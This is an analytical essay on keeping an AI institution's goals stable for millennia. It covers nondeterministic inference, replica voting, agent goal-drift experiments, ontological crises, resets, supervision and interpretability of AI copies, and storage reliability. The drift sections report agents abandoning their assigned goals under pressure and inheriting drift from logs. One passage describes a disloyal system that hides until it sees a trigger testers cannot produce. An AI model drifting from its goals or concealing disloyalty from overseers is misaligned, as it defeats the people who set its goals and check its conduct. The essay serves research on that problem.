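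A single different token usually changes the rest of the answer, because the model reads its own earlier tokens when it picks the next one. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually diverged almost at once.

Hardware has the same effect. For *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran models in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, as described in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and the length of the answers by up to 9,000 tokens. The outputs of models that reason at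 length before they answer diverged on practically every problem within about 100 tokens. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses the differences caused by changing the number of GPUs that share a single model.

### What exact repeatability costs

The most direct remedy is to make the GPU add in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. On a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. Gond and colleagues measured a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. The slowdown can be greater in a mixed batch. When only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed by 56%.

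Their own system lets the model answer at full speed, then replays each stretch of tokens in a batch of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. If the replay doesn't match, the system discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there. In the same mixed batch, this slowed the model by only about 3%. In the worst workload they tested, the system recomputed 11% of the tokens.

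*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the layout of the batch so that a protected request always has the same position and the same amount of space around it. When the other requests changed, protected requests produced the same text 53% of the time with ordinary batching and every time with the fixed layout. The fixed layout was less than 1% slower than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard software library. The guarantee holds only for one fixed combination of hardware, software and batch size.

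No institution could keep such a combination for a thousand years, so it would eventually need answers that don't depend on the machine. Cooper and colleagues partly achieve this by fixing the order of every addition in the network's matrix multiplications and using only operations whose rounding an international standard specifies bit for bit. Three generations of NVIDIA GPUs then gave identical results in all seven test cases. The previous best method did not give identical results across all three generations in any of the cases. The new method was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the old one. It does not cover some other parts of the network, whose results may still differ between machines.

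Exact repeatability therefore looks practical. Anyone preserving a goal would presumably care less about speed than a company serving millions of customers, and even a slowdown of one half would be a minor drawback if later generations could reproduce the answers.

### Votes among replicas that disagree

In Castro and Liskov's protocol with four replicas, the client waits for two matching replies. Suppose three healthy replicas answered the Feynman question under the conditions of the Thinking Machines test. No single answer made up more than 7.8% of the 1,000 answers in that test, so any two replies would match at most 7.8% of the time, and the chance of a matching pair among three is at most about 23%. The client would usually receive three different texts and could not tell whether a replica had failed.

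If the replicas voted on a short verdict such as "allow" or "refuse", they would agree far more often, because rounding would matter only when the model gave the two verdicts nearly equal probability. Those are the hardest cases and may be the ones the institution cares about most. A verdict can also be an action. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had to issue a command to another program, and in two of them changing only the layout of the batch changed the command.

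Replicas can settle close calls by having one replica propose a ruling and the others check it before they all adopt it, as Castro and Liskov do for clock readings. *DiFR* (2025) points out that checking is simple if the model, software and device are all the same, because the checker can rerun the model once and look for exact equality. Otherwise the checker has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a dishonest replica could hide a small manipulation within that margin. This gives the institution a reason to use identical machines, against the usual advice to vary them.

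The input also has to match. The standard template for one of the models Cooper and colleagues tested inserts the current date into the instructions. When one set of tests ran past midnight, the GPUs gave different answers on up to 37.6% of questions on which they would otherwise have agreed.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a language model's mistakes as honest failures, so it uses 2*f* + 1 voting agents to tolerate *f* mistaken ones, instead of the 3*f* + 1 that hostile replicas require, which saves a good deal of computing. The paper calls these mistakes "crash faults", but that term normally refers to replicas that stop and send nothing, whereas a mistaken model still votes. The smaller number is enough only if a reliable counter receives every vote and the mistakes are independent, but identical replicas make most of their mistakes together.

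### Agents under pressure

An AI system can also depart from its goal while its weights stay unchanged. Developers or operators usually give today's AI agents their goal in standing written instructions. The model works with a growing *context*, which contains those instructions and everything that has happened since. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents still follow the instructions after a long time.

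The agent managed the share portfolio of an imaginary investment firm over a series of simulated quarters. It was instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It could buy two groups of shares, each serving only one of these goals. It also received news reports and emails that favoured the goal it had not been given but never ordered it to switch. For example, an agent told to cut emissions might read that its rivals were earning more.

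Arike and colleagues measured drift as the fall in the fraction of its budget that an agent put into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. An agent that put in 80% without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift. The team tested two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and ran each test with 20 different random settings.

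All four models drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Drift fell sharply when a few added sentences told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other one.

In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while, as a means to cutting emissions, and then return to its real goal. The longer the profit phase, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares, though in the hardest conditions it was a little slow to sell shares it already held. Most models were worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones.

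When the researchers asked the agents at the end what their goal was, the answers matched their behaviour. GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal or one close to it. This is encouraging for MacAskill's plan of comparing an institution's working systems with the original, because an interview would have exposed the drift, although these agents had no reason to lie.

The length of the context was not the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, most drift scores fell a lot. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, agents tended to drift more as the number of strings increased. They conclude that agents tend to imitate the pattern of their own past behaviour, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

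### Drift that agents inherit

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with more explicit instructions and newer models, all released in 2025. Under pressure for 30 steps, none of the newer models drifted beyond small fluctuations, but GPT-4o mini still did.

The researchers then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps and continue for another 10, giving it the instructions, the goal and the full record of the weaker agent's actions, including its drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions that reason before acting resisted better, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a longer experiment with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time. Most of the others invested new money correctly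 but kept the old shares.

Another test changed the models' instructions after 15 steps, from maximising profit to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. An AI's record of its earlier actions may outweigh a later change to its goal.

The results depend heavily on the set-up. In a simulated emergency department, where the agents had to put insured patients first despite the needs of sicker ones, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing shares. GPT-5-mini drifted under vaguer instructions, but not when told that it had to use its whole budget, including the shares it already owned. In the main takeover test, all the models inherited the same record, and the agents always had only two goals to choose between.

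The inheritance result suggests a weakness in resets, one of the remedies that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose. An institution can restore the original weights every morning and verify them by fingerprint. But if the restored AI then reads the log of its predecessors' rulings and treats them as precedents, it may pick up their drift. Exact copying and voting would not help, because all the replicas would read the same log. The institution would have to let some replicas judge cases without seeing earlier rulings, and compare their verdicts with those of replicas that had. However, the isolated replicas would know nothing of what the institution had learned.

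### Systems that keep learning

The agents in these experiments had fixed weights and a single long context. A system that keeps learning can also change when its mistakes end up in its weights.

Thinking Machines ran into a version of this in *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers and adjusts its weights to make such answers more likely. One program generated answers to mathematics problems and another trained the model on them. Both used the same weights, but rounding differences led them to compute slightly different probabilities for the same words. The model was therefore, in effect, learning from a slightly different model's answers.

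In the first run, the reward collapsed partway through training. In a second, a statistical correction for the mismatch prevented the collapse. In a third, the team made the two programs agree bit for bit, and training went smoothly without the correction. Each setup was run only once, and the model's skill at mathematics failed, so this is not an example of a goal changing. The runs do show that rounding differences can accumulate once answers feed back into the weights. With fixed weights, their effects last only as long as the answers stay in the context. Silent data corruption in training carries the same risk, since a wrong result can become part of the weights that later steps build on.

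### From hours to millennia

Short tests are informative about a long-lived AI system if it runs only in short sessions. Suppose an institution starts a fresh copy of its AI every day, with the original weights and no log, and has it rule on that day's cases. Nothing accumulates from one day to the next, so a thousand years amount to about 365,000 separate one-day sessions.

Test runs without failures are informative only in proportion to their number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, a standard rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 240 runs the limit is 1.25%, which at one run per day would still allow about 4,600 failures in a thousand years. To keep the chance of any failure in a million years below 1%, the failure rate would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion runs,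 and testers would need more than 100 billion runs without a failure to show it. Copies could do those runs in parallel, so testing would be limited by computing power rather than time.

Many short runs can't replace one long run when a system keeps a log or goes on learning, because its state at the start of each day depends on all the days before. Arike and colleagues found almost no drift in some models after 8 or 16 steps and a good deal after 32. Their longest phase was 64 simulated quarters, or 16 years of trading. Their data don't show what would happen after 6,400 quarters, and the institution could find out only by running a simulation that long or by waiting to see what the real system does.

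Every test is also limited to situations that somebody has thought of. The agents chose between profit and emissions, or between insured and uninsured patients, and their instructions always made the right answer fairly clear. Nobody in 2026 can write the cases that a guardian would meet in the year 5000, and people then may not agree on which rulings count as drift.

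## Whether an exact copy of a mind keeps an exact goal

Every form of error correction compares a value with what it should be. Scrubbing compares a bit with its other copies, a file check compares the file with its fingerprint, and replicas compare their results for the same calculation. A mind that has just learned something new has no such reference, because nobody knows beforehand what it should now think. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore concede that error correction alone cannot rule out goal drift. Whether the learning affects the goal depends on where the mind stores the goal.

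### Goals in a file and goals spread through a mind

A thermostat stores its goal as a single number. An engineer can program it to predict the weather or connect it to a better boiler without changing its 20 °C target. Jim Buhler, commenting on *AGI and Lock-in* in 2023, suggested that an AGI's goals would stay fixed by default if they were this separate from the rest of the system. Finnveden agreed that people could then preserve the goals by storing the file of values with enough redundancy and error correction, and that the paper's chapter on drift would mostly not matter.

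Redundancy is not quite enough to preserve a goal stored in a file, because the rest of the mind still has to read the file and act on it. The share-trading agents in the drift experiments drifted from their goal even though nobody altered the written instructions that stated it.

Human minds don't seem to have such a file. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that change people's goals: bodily conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. They suspect people respond this way because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could remove or weaken these causes. If a system explicitly aims at almost exactly what its training rewards, it is hard to see why training would favour versions whose goals change.

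That is a good reason not to expect drift that serves some purpose, but a weaker reason not to expect accidental drift, which can happen whenever learning alters weights that hold both the goal and the knowledge. Training a language model usually adjusts all its weights together, so today's models are more like the brain than the thermostat.

Some goals differ between copies from the start, even when the files are identical, because they refer to whoever holds them. If an emulated person wants to be happy, an exact copy wants its own happiness, and the two could come into conflict over the same resources.

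### When a goal's words stop fitting the world

Suppose founders in 1900 had stored a mind to enforce one rule: no surgeon may take a heart from a living person. To them, a person died when the heart and lungs stopped for good, and the brain stopped with them. Half a century later, mechanical ventilators could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating such patients as dead. "Living" had covered several functions that always stopped together, and ventilators separated them. Once the stored mind learned about ventilators, it would have to decide which functions make a person "living", and the founders' views might not settle the question.

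This is a mild case of what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an *ontological crisis*. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model, the goal may no longer be well defined once the agent adopts a better model. In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

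Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, for example by having it maximise a reward signal, because the agent will have inputs whatever it learns about physics. But de Blanc points out that the reward is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the designers care about, and that the agent might manipulate the signal.

He proposes instead to translate the goal from the old model into the new one, and tests this on a toy problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

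De Blanc's program looks for two tables of probabilities, one that matches each new place to the old ones and one that matches each old place to the new ones. It adjusts both until each model, after translation, predicts the effects of the agent's steps and what it will see as nearly as possible as the other model does. This is the best result from ten runs:

| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor |
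| --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

To value a new place, the agent averages the values of the old places that match it. The new right end therefore gets a value of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect.

The same table gives a less obvious answer if the original goal was to stand in the third place. New place 4 then gets a value of 1 and new place 3 about a half, so the agent goes to place 4. That is right if the founders wanted the agent next to the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. In the old corridor these were the same place, so the founders never had to say which they meant. The ventilator creates the same kind of ambiguity in the rule about hearts.

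Translation also loses detail. If the agent translates the new middle place into the old model and back, it returns to the middle place only 28% of the time. An institution that changed its world-view many times would therefore preserve its goals better by translating from the founders' model each time, if it could, rather than from the latest translation.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for a particular class of simple models, and applying it to large ones would take too much computation.

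### Asking the original mind again

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution could keep its goals even if some of the minds in it drifted. It doesn't offer a way to stop individual minds from drifting.

The basic remedy is to start the stored mind afresh as a judge for each hard case. The judge learns only what the case requires, so nothing else can have changed its values. But it must first be briefed on the facts it needs. A judge from 1900 would have to learn what a ventilator does and how doctors test a brain. A judge from 10,000 years ago might have to learn so much that its values would be almost as open to change as those of a system that had run all along. The remedy also assumes that somebody can write a fair briefing.

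To reduce the influence of the briefing, the institution can start many copies and give them the evidence and arguments in different orders. A judge that first hears that the patient's heart is beating and his skin is warm may decide that he is alive and interpret the rest accordingly, while another that first hears that his brain has stopped for good may decide that he is dead. If the verdict depends on the order, it depends on something that the judges themselves consider irrelevant. The copies can also discuss the case together, and some can advise on how to brief others.

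Ten arguments have about 3.6 million possible orders, so the institution could try only a sample. If 100 copies each hear the arguments in a random order and all reach the same verdict, the institution can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of orders would produce a different one. This takes 100 times as much computing as a single ruling, which is practical for rare questions. However, unanimity is evidence of a faithful ruling only if the copies don't share a bias.

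Systems that do everyday work cannot start afresh for every decision, but the institution can reset them often to a thoroughly tested state. Shorter sessions also make testing easier, because testers have fewer possible histories to consider. However, each reset destroys what the system has learned, which makes long projects difficult. Drift can also survive a reset if it remains in something the system reads afterwards, such as a log, as Menon and colleagues' handover experiment showed.

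On long projects, copies that have spent less time on the work can supervise those that have spent more. An AI researcher might work on a problem for months while copies with far less exposure to it approve or reject each new design. The supervisors don't need to understand everything, because their job is to prevent disasters. If a supervisor receives an accurate summary of what the researcher now wants and is sure that it breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken, the institution has reason to suspect goal drift.

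A selective summary can make almost any good decision sound terrible. "Surgeons now take beating hearts from patients" is true but would horrify a judge from 1900. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore say that the institution needs either a strict definition of a faithful summary or supervisors who object only when they are very sure. Supervisors who rarely object would let slow drift through, while those who object more readily would block legitimate learning.

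Supervisors could also inspect a system's internal calculations, and so notice a change of goal without hearing the argument that caused it. The three authors estimate the work involved using made-up numbers, supposing that a human-level AI could understand 50,000 weights in 50 days. At that speed, a network with a trillion weights would take one copy 2.7 million years, or a million copies working in parallel under three years. The authors are unsure how interpretable future systems will be, but they think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough.

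Inspection matters because tests of behaviour can miss disloyalty. A system that had turned disloyal could behave well until it received a signal that no tester can produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. The system could quickly verify the factors by multiplying them.

They also suggest keeping the interpretation of the goal in one place. The other systems would then need only to want to do what the central source would say, which is easier to check than whether each has the right complex values. A lone source would be a single point of failure, so they would have several that settle their differences before anyone acts on a ruling. Over interstellar distances, the other systems would have to wait years for an answer.

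The last remedy is to avoid inquiries that unsettle the goal. If some argument regularly divides the copies or alarms the supervisors, the institution can choose a safe but inferior option and build weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the other AI systems. It could also stop philosophy, or even all technological and social change. A goal that would prove incoherent on reflection could then last, because nobody would reflect on it.

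This would also prevent improvements that the founders might have welcomed, and an institution that stopped technological progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that all institutions that pursue philosophy far enough might eventually behave alike, for instance if there are moral truths to discover. Only institutions that refused some inquiries could then preserve very different goals, and the three researchers hope that few would refuse.

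Given these options, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

### A wrong argument that convinces every copy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, raised the most serious objection in the discussion under *AGI and Lock-in* in October 2022. He imagines a civilisation locked into hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter and that net pleasure should be maximised. It makes *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure from given resources. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but the civilisation's AI systems all accept it because they share a flaw in reasoning, and they fill the universe with something the founders did not intend.

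In this story no bit has flipped, and in one sense no goal has changed. The systems still want pleasure, but a bad argument has misled them about what produces it. Fresh judges would make the same mistake, in whatever order they heard the evidence, because they have the same flaw. The Ariane 5 failed in a similar way, because its main and backup computers ran the same software and the same overflow shut down both.

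The civilisation could try to avoid this by locking in a particular design of hedonium instead of pleasure in general. Dai answers that the original design may already be flawed. The systems might also accept a wrong argument about strategy, such as one for bargaining with civilisations in other universes that they can never contact.

Finnveden broadly agreed. He considered it an open question how reliable the thinking would be in civilisations that want to keep thinking about their values. He guessed that competent ones would probably succeed, because it is hard for many open-minded people with unlimited time and resources to stay wrong for ever. He was more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their current views, which are the ones most likely to want exact preservation.

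Dai also doubted that anyone could design a filter to catch every argument that exploits such a flaw. Finnveden replied that the institution could be unreasonably conservative, with most AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. He added, "This seems like a bad idea."

Dai asked whether technology and philosophy can be separated, since using a new technology safely often requires settling philosophical questions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think purely technological progress is unlikely to change values. But the ventilator supports Dai's point, because doctors had to ask what death is once machines could keep patients breathing.

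Riedel replied to Dai that the paper mostly argues about what is feasible, not what is desirable or likely. Dai answered that feasibility matters less than how much value lock-in would sacrifice, for example if the only workable method lost 99% of the universe's potential value. He acknowledged that this might be unfair, because he already thought lock-in feasible for anyone willing to make extreme sacrifices, and others might not. Both sides accept that stability is possible with enough sacrifice, but they disagree about whether a civilisation could also keep thinking.

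### Errors above the level of bits

Some critics of AI safety research make a broader objection. Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, argues that no method can safely contain the effects of machinery that learns and sustains itself, and asks whether the problem is unsolvable. Ellen's wiki page *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes a research field meant to prove this with impossibility theorems.

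On this view, error correction doesn't carry over from one level of a system to the next, which matters for preserving goals. Redundant copies catch flipped bits, checksums catch damaged messages, and virus scanners catch some hostile programs, but none of these detects a neural network that has learned the wrong thing. Engineers have to define "error" again at each higher level, and the definition becomes vaguer.

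People have the same difficulty. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* notes that they misspell words, make small logical errors, write whole programs on faulty assumptions and hold mistaken political views for decades. They correct most mistakes quickly but reinforce some for years.

The objection is right that perfect storage doesn't bring perfect judgement, but errors at higher levels don't have to accumulate. Anders Sandberg argued on a Future of Life Institute podcast that error-prone processes, once reliable enough, can be combined into one with a much lower error rate, and that something like this might happen with AI. Von Neumann proved a version of this for computers built from gates that err less than about 0.7% of the time. A panel of judges can use the same principle without a definition of the right answer, because voting requires only comparable verdicts. But voting removes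 only mistakes that differ from judge to judge, so it doesn't help in Dai's case.

A result from computer science also bears on whether a goal can be checked the way a file can. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains how Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to safety. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will ever do something unsafe could also tell whether any given program will stop, which is known to be impossible.

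The theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it covers all possible programs and an institution could choose one that it can analyse. It also doesn't strictly apply to a network that reads a limited amount of text and always finishes, since testers could in principle try every input. In practice, a network that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to test. Testers can check in minutes whether two files of weights are identical, but nobody has a similar test for whether two different sets of weights have the same goal.

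### Systems that change themselves

Goals are harder to preserve in an AGI that rewrites its own software. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that the usual safeguards would work on such a system at or above human level. If some parts are fixed and others adapt, he expects the adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones. The system might also persuade or bribe someone to change the fixed parts. Having several AI systems watch one another guarantees nothing unless they have suitable motives. Human goals are also so ambiguous that a precise copy of them may not be coherent.

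He would instead give the system a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change. One version relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose that a revision always brings any two possible sets of goals closer together, multiplying the distance between them by at most *c*, where *c* is below 1. Repeated revisions then settle on a single end point. If the first revision moves the goals by a distance *d*, all the revisions together can never move them further than

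*d* / (1 − *c*)

With *c* = 0.9 and a first step of 0.01, the goals never move more than 0.1 from where they began, even after a billion revisions.

The end point depends only on the revision rule, so a system that started with the wrong goals would end up in the same place as one that started with the right goals. The founders would therefore have to build their values into the rule itself. The theorem also assumes that the rule stays the same, whereas new knowledge could change how a system revises itself. Goertzel considers versions in which the metagoal changes too, but he only sketches the proofs.

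His doubts about safeguards are a weaker objection to the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* than to AI systems that competition forces to keep improving. The institution has no rivals, so it could forbid self-modification and accept being less capable.

### Whether resetting a mind harms it

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that frequently resetting human minds, or subjecting them to some kinds of testing, would raise severe ethical problems. AI systems might also be *moral patients*, beings whose interests matter morally, in which case an institution that relied on resets could be a moral catastrophe.

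If an institution started 100 copies of its judge every day and erased them afterwards, it would start and end about 36 billion minds in a million years, roughly a third of the number of humans ever born. Testing could be worse than erasure. The three authors suggest that testers could learn an emulated person's real motives by holding thousands of conversations with separate copies, putting some under great stress, giving them drugs, or leaving them for years in an artificial environment.

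They reply that what harms an AGI may differ a lot from what harms a human, and that designers might be able to build systems for which resets are harmless. That is possible, but nobody knows how to confirm it, and it wouldn't help with emulations, which would presumably object to the same things people do. They also ask whether unscrupulous people could build such an institution. A moral objection wouldn't stop such people, but it would restrain founders who cared about the welfare of the minds they stored, leaving those founders fewer ways to keep the minds faithful.

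## How low the residual error rate could be pushed

An institution can reset a mind to its original state only if it still has an intact copy of that state. The chance that such a copy survives a thousand or a million years depends on the *residual error rate*, the rate of errors that remain after all correction and voting. Nearly all of these errors come from causes that affect every copy at once, which are much harder to measure than random bit flips.

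### Random flips alone

A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. At the flip rate Finnveden assumed, 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, a single copy has about 120 flips a day, or 44 million in 1,000 years. By the formula for repetition, three copies with a daily majority vote have about a 0.2% chance of even one wrong bit over that time, and five copies have a chance of about one in ten trillion. At the highest error rate recorded in Google's servers, 110 times Finnveden's, five copies would still have only about a one in eight million chance of a wrong bit.

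Memory errors are much more frequent in space. Yearby and colleagues' counts from the Cluster satellites work out to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ flips per bit per day, 100,000 times Finnveden's rate. The table shows how many wrong bits to expect if flips are independent.

| Copies, voted daily | Terabyte, 1,000 years, Finnveden's rate | Terabyte, 1,000 years, Cluster's rate | Petabyte, a billion years, Cluster's rate |
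| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 44 million | a third of the file | half the file |
| 3 | 0.002 | 20 million | half the file |
| 5 | 10⁻¹³ | 100 | 100 billion |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0005 | 500,000 |
| 9 | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 |
| 11 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

In Cluster's memory, five copies of a petabyte would lose a bit about every four days, while eleven copies would probably keep every bit for a billion years. A Reed–Solomon code would be even more reliable and would need 14% extra storage, compared with 1,000% for eleven copies.

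At Finnveden's error rate, the weights hardly need a daily vote. If five copies of the terabyte went unchecked for 1,000 years and were then compared in a single vote, the chance of any bit being wrong afterwards would be about 1.3%. In practice the disks would fail centuries earlier, so the reason to check them often is to find failed disks.

### Flips that come in bursts

These figures use an average flip rate, but real rates vary. In the inner radiation belt, bits in Cluster's memory flipped about 100 times as often as outside the belts. With five copies, losses grow with the cube of the flip rate, so one day at 100 times the normal rate causes as many losses as a million normal days.

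If all the copies go through such a day together once every 1,000 days, the average flip rate rises by only 10%, but five copies lose about 1,000 times as many bits and eleven lose about a billion times as many. The petabyte with eleven copies would then have about 15,000 wrong bits after a billion years. Seventeen copies would reduce the expected number to about 0.000003, and voting hourly instead of daily would also prevent most of the errors.

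More copies can overcome some other kinds of correlation too. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a group of copies that always share one fate, while the rest fail independently. The group is worth as much as a single copy. If a fraction *r* of the *M* copies belongs to it, the whole collection is as safe as

1 + (1 − *r*) × *M*

independent copies. If half the copies share one fate, eight are as safe as five independent ones, and if 90% do, the operator needs 40. Sandberg and Armstrong also consider a correlation so strong that the operator has to square the number of copies. Their logarithmic schedule to base 10 requires twelve copies after a billion years, so squaring gives 144, which is a lot for a library but not for a civilisation guarding one file.

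### Errors that reach every copy

Extra copies do not protect against an event that damages all of them. Suppose that one in a million of the flips in each copy comes from an event that flips the same bit in all five. A faulty repair program could do this by writing a wrong value back to every copy, though a particle could not if the copies were in different buildings. At Finnveden's rate, each copy of a petabyte has 120,000 flips a day, so 0.12 a day would be shared, and the institution would lose a bit about every eight days, compared with about every ten trillion years if the flips were independent.

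If *β* is the share of flips that strike every copy, the rate of wrong bits after voting is roughly

C(*N*, *k*) × *q*ᵏ + *β* × *q*

per bit per day, where *q* is the chance that a bit in one copy flips in a day and *k* is the smallest majority of *N* copies. Extra copies and more frequent scrubbing shrink only the first term. This is what happens with five copies at Finnveden's rate:

| Share of flips that strike all copies | Time between wrong bits, petabyte | Wrong bits in 1,000 years, terabyte |
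| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 10 trillion years | 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 in a trillion | 23,000 years | 0.00004 |
| 1 in a billion | 23 years | 0.04 |
| 1 in a million | 8 days | 44 |

For the terabyte to have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 years without an error, no more than about one flip in four billion can be shared. That standard may be stricter than necessary, since most random flips do little harm to a model. But if the weights are 16-bit floats, about three of the 44 wrong bits in the last row would be top exponent bits, and flipping one of those can turn a weight of 0.01 into 655.

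A fingerprint would expose the damage, and the institution could undo it using a copy that the repair program couldn't reach. The total would then depend on whatever could spoil both the working copies and the spare one, such as sabotage, neglect or a war. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common-mode risks to dominate in practice. They write that, beyond a certain point, the chance of losing all the copies to separate accidents is so small that adding more copies brings no further advantage.

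Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not deny this, and in *AGI and Lock-in* they assume independence only for small hardware errors. They disagree with the sceptics mainly about how rare the remaining common causes of error would be.

Suppose all of these together have a fixed chance *c* per year of ruining every copy. A 99% chance of getting through 1,000 years requires *c* to be about 1 in 100,000. Toby Ord estimates the risk to today's humanity from natural catastrophes at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year, which is a tenth of that limit. A 99% chance of getting through a million years would require *c* to be about one in 100 million, a hundredth of Ord's rate. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a software fault or a disloyal administrator.

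### Showing that failures are rare

To show with 95% confidence that *c* is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the institution would need about 300,000 failure-free system-years, because *n* trials without a failure put the upper limit at 3/*n*.

That is expensive but not absurd. Rosenthal (2010), in *Keeping Bits Safe*, imagines a storage system that costs $50,000 and lasts ten years. Running 30,000 of them for ten years would cost $1.5 billion. But the test would cover only the first ten years of each system, and the systems would share suppliers and software and all be on Earth. Some older programs count seconds in a 32-bit number that runs out in January 2038. A ten-year test that ended in 2037 could show 300,000 perfect system-years, and every machine with that fault could then fail on the same day.

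Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied what a failure-free record proves. Their tester doesn't know a program's failure rate and starts with a probability for each possible value. Every hour without a failure makes the high rates less plausible. If the tester starts with no opinion at all and the program runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

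*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of working for another 1,000. An institution that has run for 100 years without a fault has a 9% chance of running for another 1,000 without one, if its record is the only evidence. For a 99% chance, it would need a faultless record of 99,000 years. That is about a third of the figure from the 3/*n* rule, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the two methods generally agree to within a factor of ten.

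A tester with a good reason to expect reliability can start from a stronger belief. But Littlewood and Strigini find that a tester who can run only 1,000 hours of tests must essentially believe from the beginning that the system will run for a million hours to end up giving it an even chance of doing so. Physics and the measured rates justify such a belief for random bit flips, but the support is much weaker for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, a tester with no other information should give it a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding next time, which is 92% after ten successes out of ten.

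Their example of a proven product is the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Then, on 15 January 1990, a bug in software that the switches shared disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours, as much downtime as the limit allowed in 180 years.

Rare faults are also a particular problem for systems meant to last. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers would almost never see such a fault, but a system that ran for 1,000 years would have an 18% chance of an error from any given one, and it would probably contain many.

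Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated test times for aircraft software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. One system would have to run for 1.1 million years before testers could expect to see a failure. With 10,000 systems running side by side, it would take 114 years.

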